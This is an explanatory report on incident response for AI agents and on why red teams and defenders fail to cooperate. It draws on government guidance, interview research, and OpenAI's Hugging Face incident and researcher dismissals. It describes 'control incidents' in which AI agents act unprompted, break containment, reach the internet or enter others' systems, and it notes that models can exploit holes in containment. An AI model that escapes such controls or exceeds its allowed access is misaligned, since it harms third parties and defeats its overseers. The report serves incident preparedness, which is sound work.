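US officials had rehearsed for AI incidents two years earlier. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between CISA and private companies, brought together more than 50 specialists to talk through their response to one, and it held a second exercise that September. CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses and what CISA does with the information. These efforts concentrated on attacks against AI systems and offered less help to a company whose own AI system was the attacker.

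NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) covers that case. Its ten voluntary practices address preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's limits. The definition excludes harm caused by prompt injection, because an attacker gave those instructions. A separate category covers near-misses, which had a foreseeable risk of becoming control incidents.

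The agencies want companies to agree in advance how they will recognise and score the severity of both. A company might give one point to an agent that tries a blocked address, two to agents that coordinate across separate runs, three to an agent that reaches the internet and four to one that enters somebody else's system. It might then require an immediate stop at two or above. The activity on 27 June would have scored at least two, so the rule would have required a stop without a decision by the on-call staff. But the document lists severity scores as an area for future work, so companies will have to devise their own for now. If each uses a different scale, their reports will be hard to compare, as their response times are.

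Another practice is to run drills, which should cover detection, recovery and reporting as well as response. A tabletop discussion can show whether people know whom to call, and a live drill could measure how long they take to respond. For example, a red team could have a harmless agent contact a forbidden address on a Sunday, then record when a monitor flags it, when someone with authority answers, when the run stops and when an evaluator joins the call. Repeating the drill every few months would give a company separate detection and containment times, which most of the organisations in these incidents could not provide.

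The agencies recommend that companies set up a channel for outsiders to report that the company's AI agents may be attacking them. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to send the server name from its evidence. The channel would work only if the victim could guess which company to contact. Hugging Face had at least narrowed it down to the leading labs, but a small business that found strange traffic in its logs probably couldn't. The agencies also recommend that companies coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

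The agencies also want companies to red-team their controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems, and to verify containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. OpenAI's restart on 7 July illustrates why. The agencies say companies should use AI for this kind of red teaming only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. A model that finds a hole in its containment can also go through it, so the first test of a new barrier needs either a human attacker or a second, independent barrier.

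## Why attackers, defenders and model builders fail to cooperate

When OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert, the evaluators who knew what the agents were allowed to do apparently took no part in the decision. Organisation A's analysts dismissed a genuine alert because they didn't know whose server it concerned. A contact list and a shared channel might have helped in both cases. But people who test AI systems describe pressures that would keep teams from cooperating even if everyone knew who to call.

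For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or manage its risks. They revised their questions after two pilot interviews. The other 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. Six of those 15 people worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, and four were contractors or worked on government projects. Ren and colleagues then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

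These interviews can show how a barrier works, but not how common it is. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and some joined on an earlier interviewee's recommendation. Most were attackers, so the defenders and managers they complained about had little chance to give their side. Large American AI companies may also work differently.

Ren and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Ali and colleagues that reached similar conclusions. It identified three obstacles for people who promote ethics inside technology companies: pressure to launch products, the difficulty of measuring ethics in companies that rely on metrics, and reorganisations that break up working relationships. The 2025 interviews strongly support the point about launches but contain little about reorganisations, although one red teamer described colleagues who left or moved to other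 work because of the pornographic material they had to review.

### Disagreement about what counts as a weakness

Contractors told Ren and colleagues that their job was to imitate hackers and find security flaws. Staff at technology companies were more likely to describe the job as judging how a system and its users respond. If a contractor reports that a chatbot has no security flaws, a product manager may wrongly conclude that it is safe for children.

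Some organisations use a list of keywords to decide whether an answer is harmful. One interviewee tested a government chatbot against four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. Another worked in a team of four at a social media company, where each person watched for a separate set of keywords and the team discussed nothing else. A list makes it easy to agree on whether a test failed, but a harmful answer that contains none of the words will pass. A product manager in school education said his team also looks for misleading answers, which it calls "not good" instead of "harmful". A keyword list would not catch a fluent but wrong explanation of photosynthesis, for example.

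Teams can also use the same word for different things. Suppose a red team reports that an assistant "leaks data". A model trainer may think this means the model repeats text from its training data, and spend a week checking for that. But the red team meant that the assistant had sent a user's calendar to a stranger, which the product team could have stopped by removing a permission. Similarly, a security analyst may say "fixed" to mean that the attack no longer works, while a trainer may mean that it now works 2% of the time instead of 30%.

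Majumdar and colleagues say there is still no agreement on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to assess its results. They recommend borrowing from conventional security, which uses shared catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK to describe attack techniques. Microsoft's scheme for describing findings serves a similar purpose within the company. With either one, the trainer in the example would have seen at once which data left the system and how.

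However, Ren and colleagues found that defenders who see the shared categories before a test often strengthen the system against exactly those attacks. The test then overstates how safe the system is against other attacks. Neither group measured whether a common vocabulary speeds up repairs. A company could start by giving the same ten findings to a trainer, a security analyst and a product engineer, then comparing how severe they rate each finding and who they think should fix it.

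### Credit for finding, but not for fixing

A manager told one interviewee to use his imagination and avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. Ren and colleagues think such instructions push red teams to look for new weaknesses instead of thoroughly testing known ones. The manager's assumption is also risky, since UK AISI used a publicly known method to get past the safeguards of a leading system.

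A red team that gets credit only for new findings has little reason to help with repairs. Suppose its members can spend two days either retesting a fix or finding two new weaknesses. The retest adds nothing to their total, and if it shows that the fix failed, it also annoys the engineers. After a few months, the team could have 40 findings and only five confirmed repairs. The engineers also have little reason to work on repairs if their managers judge them on new features, since every hour they spend on a repair delays those features.

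Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a contest to collect clever failures, and they recommend tracking each repair. A company could also judge the red and blue teams together on the share of serious findings they fix and retest within 30 days, so that each team would need the other. But this measure would also reward the red team for reporting only problems that are easy to fix, and both teams for calling a difficult problem minor. Someone outside both teams would have to decide which findings are serious, and the company would have to keep a separate record of those still open after 30 days. The proposal is reasonable but has not been tested.

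### Blame, and junior staff who have to deliver bad news

One red teamer said in an interview that, on the fifth day of a test, their boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on". Another interviewee had tested an AI system for weather forecasting. His team got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors and produced fake disaster reports. The leadership first thought the reports might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it.

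In both cases the red team had done its job. But a successful attack makes the defenders look bad and gives their managers a problem that is expensive to fix, while the harm the fix might prevent is still hypothetical. Ren and colleagues quote earlier research on conventional red teams, which found that grading defenders on their response often leads to "blame shifting, distrust, and lowered morale". Defenders who expect blame have good reason to reveal as little as possible about how their system works.

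The usual remedy is a blameless review, in which participants examine what the organisation did or failed to do without looking for a culprit. Majumdar and colleagues recommend this approach for AI red teaming. Much earlier, in 2011, Abbass and colleagues suggested that the red team act out an attacker's motives and likely behaviour, so that defenders understand the attack instead of just receiving a poor score. Ren and colleagues present this as a proposal and give no results. Neither idea would have helped the weather system much, because changing how teams discuss failures doesn't fund a redesign.

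Differences in rank make the problem worse. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in a senior engineer's design has to persuade someone who knows the system better and may influence the intern's next job. Earlier research by Widder and colleagues found that companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or other underrepresented staff. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in red teaming. At one company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women.

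Microsoft's red team can take its findings straight to senior executives, but that access would help less at a company whose executives want the blue team to win.

Better tools changed the balance between red and blue teams in at least one case. A red teamer began using ChatGPT to turn single pieces of false information into many convincing variants, which let a small team produce far more material for its attacks. He says the red team eventually led the exercises instead of the blue team. This is one person's account, and defenders don't necessarily fix more of the problems an exercise reveals when the red team leads it. Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, often because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to the work.

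Merging the red and blue teams doesn't necessarily remove conflict, because the merged team can still clash with the product director over the launch date. In several of the organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. One of them, an engineer, tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up. Her team simulated attacks every day and worked out where and how to fix the problems, much as a purple team would. Yet colleagues still joked that the product director and the red team were "always on opposing sides", because early test results fell short of what Apple's App Store required.

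### Tests that start too late

Eleven interviewees said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it began just before public release. By then, the company has spent most of the budget and may have announced a date. Suppose a red team finds that an assistant can forward private files without asking the user. During design, an engineer could add a confirmation step in a day. A week before launch, the same change may affect the interface, the tests and the instructions for customers, and take three weeks. The company then has a much stronger reason to ignore the weakness, because fixing it could delay the launch.

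OpenAI may have faced the same pressure before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to the company on 29 October 2026. According to the lawmakers, who cite *The New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the employees who saw the problem told executives who could act on it, and better communication alone would not have been enough.

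Competition adds to the pressure. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her employer didn't want to be the least compliant company in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least", because regulators were then unlikely to single it out. A red team at such a company may find many weaknesses, but the company will repair only the few that could attract a regulator's attention.

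Ren and colleagues want red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper and red teamers seem less disruptive. The argument is convincing and fits Microsoft's experience, but the interviews don't compare products tested early with those tested late.

Early involvement also has a drawback. In the same interviews, one researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws that follow from the training, and become less creative. The longer they work alongside the builders, the more likely this becomes. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation for a fresh view. A company could have its own red team advise from the start and let outsiders attack the nearly finished product, if it leaves enough time before launch to fix what they find. Outsiders can only do this well if staff are allowed to talk to them,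 which became the subject of a public dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

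On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with their social media posts.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. |
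| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her that the reason was access to an executive's email. She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. |

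They also deny leaking information to *The Information* for an article about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to limit such designs.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but gave no specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

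Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

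### Unclear rules for talking to outside testers

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". Both could be right, because a company can have a clear rule against giving confidential material to outsiders and then invite outsiders in to read it. After that, its employees can't follow the rule literally and need to know exactly what the exception covers.

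A reviewer might message an engineer on a Sunday about a confusing log. To understand it, the reviewer needs to know how a certain server was set up, and the approved documents don't explain that. The engineer could answer straight away, because helping the review is their job, or wait for permission from a manager who is away until Tuesday. If nobody has written down which answers need permission, a helpful reply on Sunday may look like a breach a month later.

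The engineer also risks much more by sharing too much than by sharing too little, because an improper disclosure can end a career, while a two-day delay will probably go unnoticed. Unclear rules therefore encourage silence even in a company that wants its staff to cooperate, and a sudden dismissal without a public explanation makes silence look even safer. This would be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals.

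The size of the effect is much harder to judge. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers at OpenAI have become afraid to speak, but Korbak's group has left the company and is a party to the dispute. A count of contacts between OpenAI's staff and outside testers before and after October would be better evidence, as would an anonymous survey.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI punished people for cooperating with testers. If the company has proof that someone passed on model designs, the case is mainly about a leak and has little bearing on ordinary work with METR. If it used a minor breach as an excuse to remove critics, that would damage cooperation far more than unclear rules do. The three dismissals may also have had different causes, since the reason Wang reports concerns an executive's email, not an outside tester. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain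 by 13 November what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also want it to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. With access that broad, a general ban on sharing confidential material would offer little guidance.

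A workable rule might let named employees answer any question about an incident through a channel that the company runs and records. They would need permission only to discuss customer data or the design of unreleased models, and a named person would have to answer each request for permission within four hours, including at weekends. An investigator's question about a server, asked on a Sunday, would then need no permission. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the finished report of the Hugging Face review, but that right did not cover conversations, where investigators do much of their work.

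### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to limit sharing. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The allegation is unproven, but it helps explain why a company might be nervous about private channels. Disappearing messages, for example, protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also destroy the record that could show whether an employee leaked anything.

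Attack methods need particular care because a jailbreak may fit into a single message and work for anyone who pastes it into a chatbot. If the fix requires retraining, the method could stay useful to criminals for weeks. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the method. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten people and about 39% with 50 (1 − 0.99^50). This is a good reason to keep a working attack off a company-wide mailing list, but not to withhold it from the two engineers who have to stop it. The rest of the company can usually manage with a description of the weakness without the exact prompt.

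Tests also need some surprise, because defenders who know which attacks are coming can prepare for those and leave themselves open to others. But this secrecy is only useful until the test ends, and keeping it up afterwards delays repairs. In the European bank tests, the blue team learns the details once the test is over.

Legal exposure is a more awkward reason because it doesn't expire in the same way. A report that describes a serious weakness could later help prove in court that the company knew about it and released the product anyway. Test records may also contain customers' personal data, which the company may have no right to share. Lawyers therefore have reason to want fewer written findings and fewer recipients, while engineers need detailed records to reproduce an attack and check the fix. Ren and colleagues note that companies also avoid publishing red-team results to protect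 their reputations.

Removing personal data before sharing a finding usually has little downside. Withholding the finding from the people who could fix it makes the harm that would lead to a lawsuit more likely, even though a lawyer may think it prudent. A company worried about its records would do better to document the repair as carefully as the weakness, with dates, so that the file also shows how it responded after learning of the problem.
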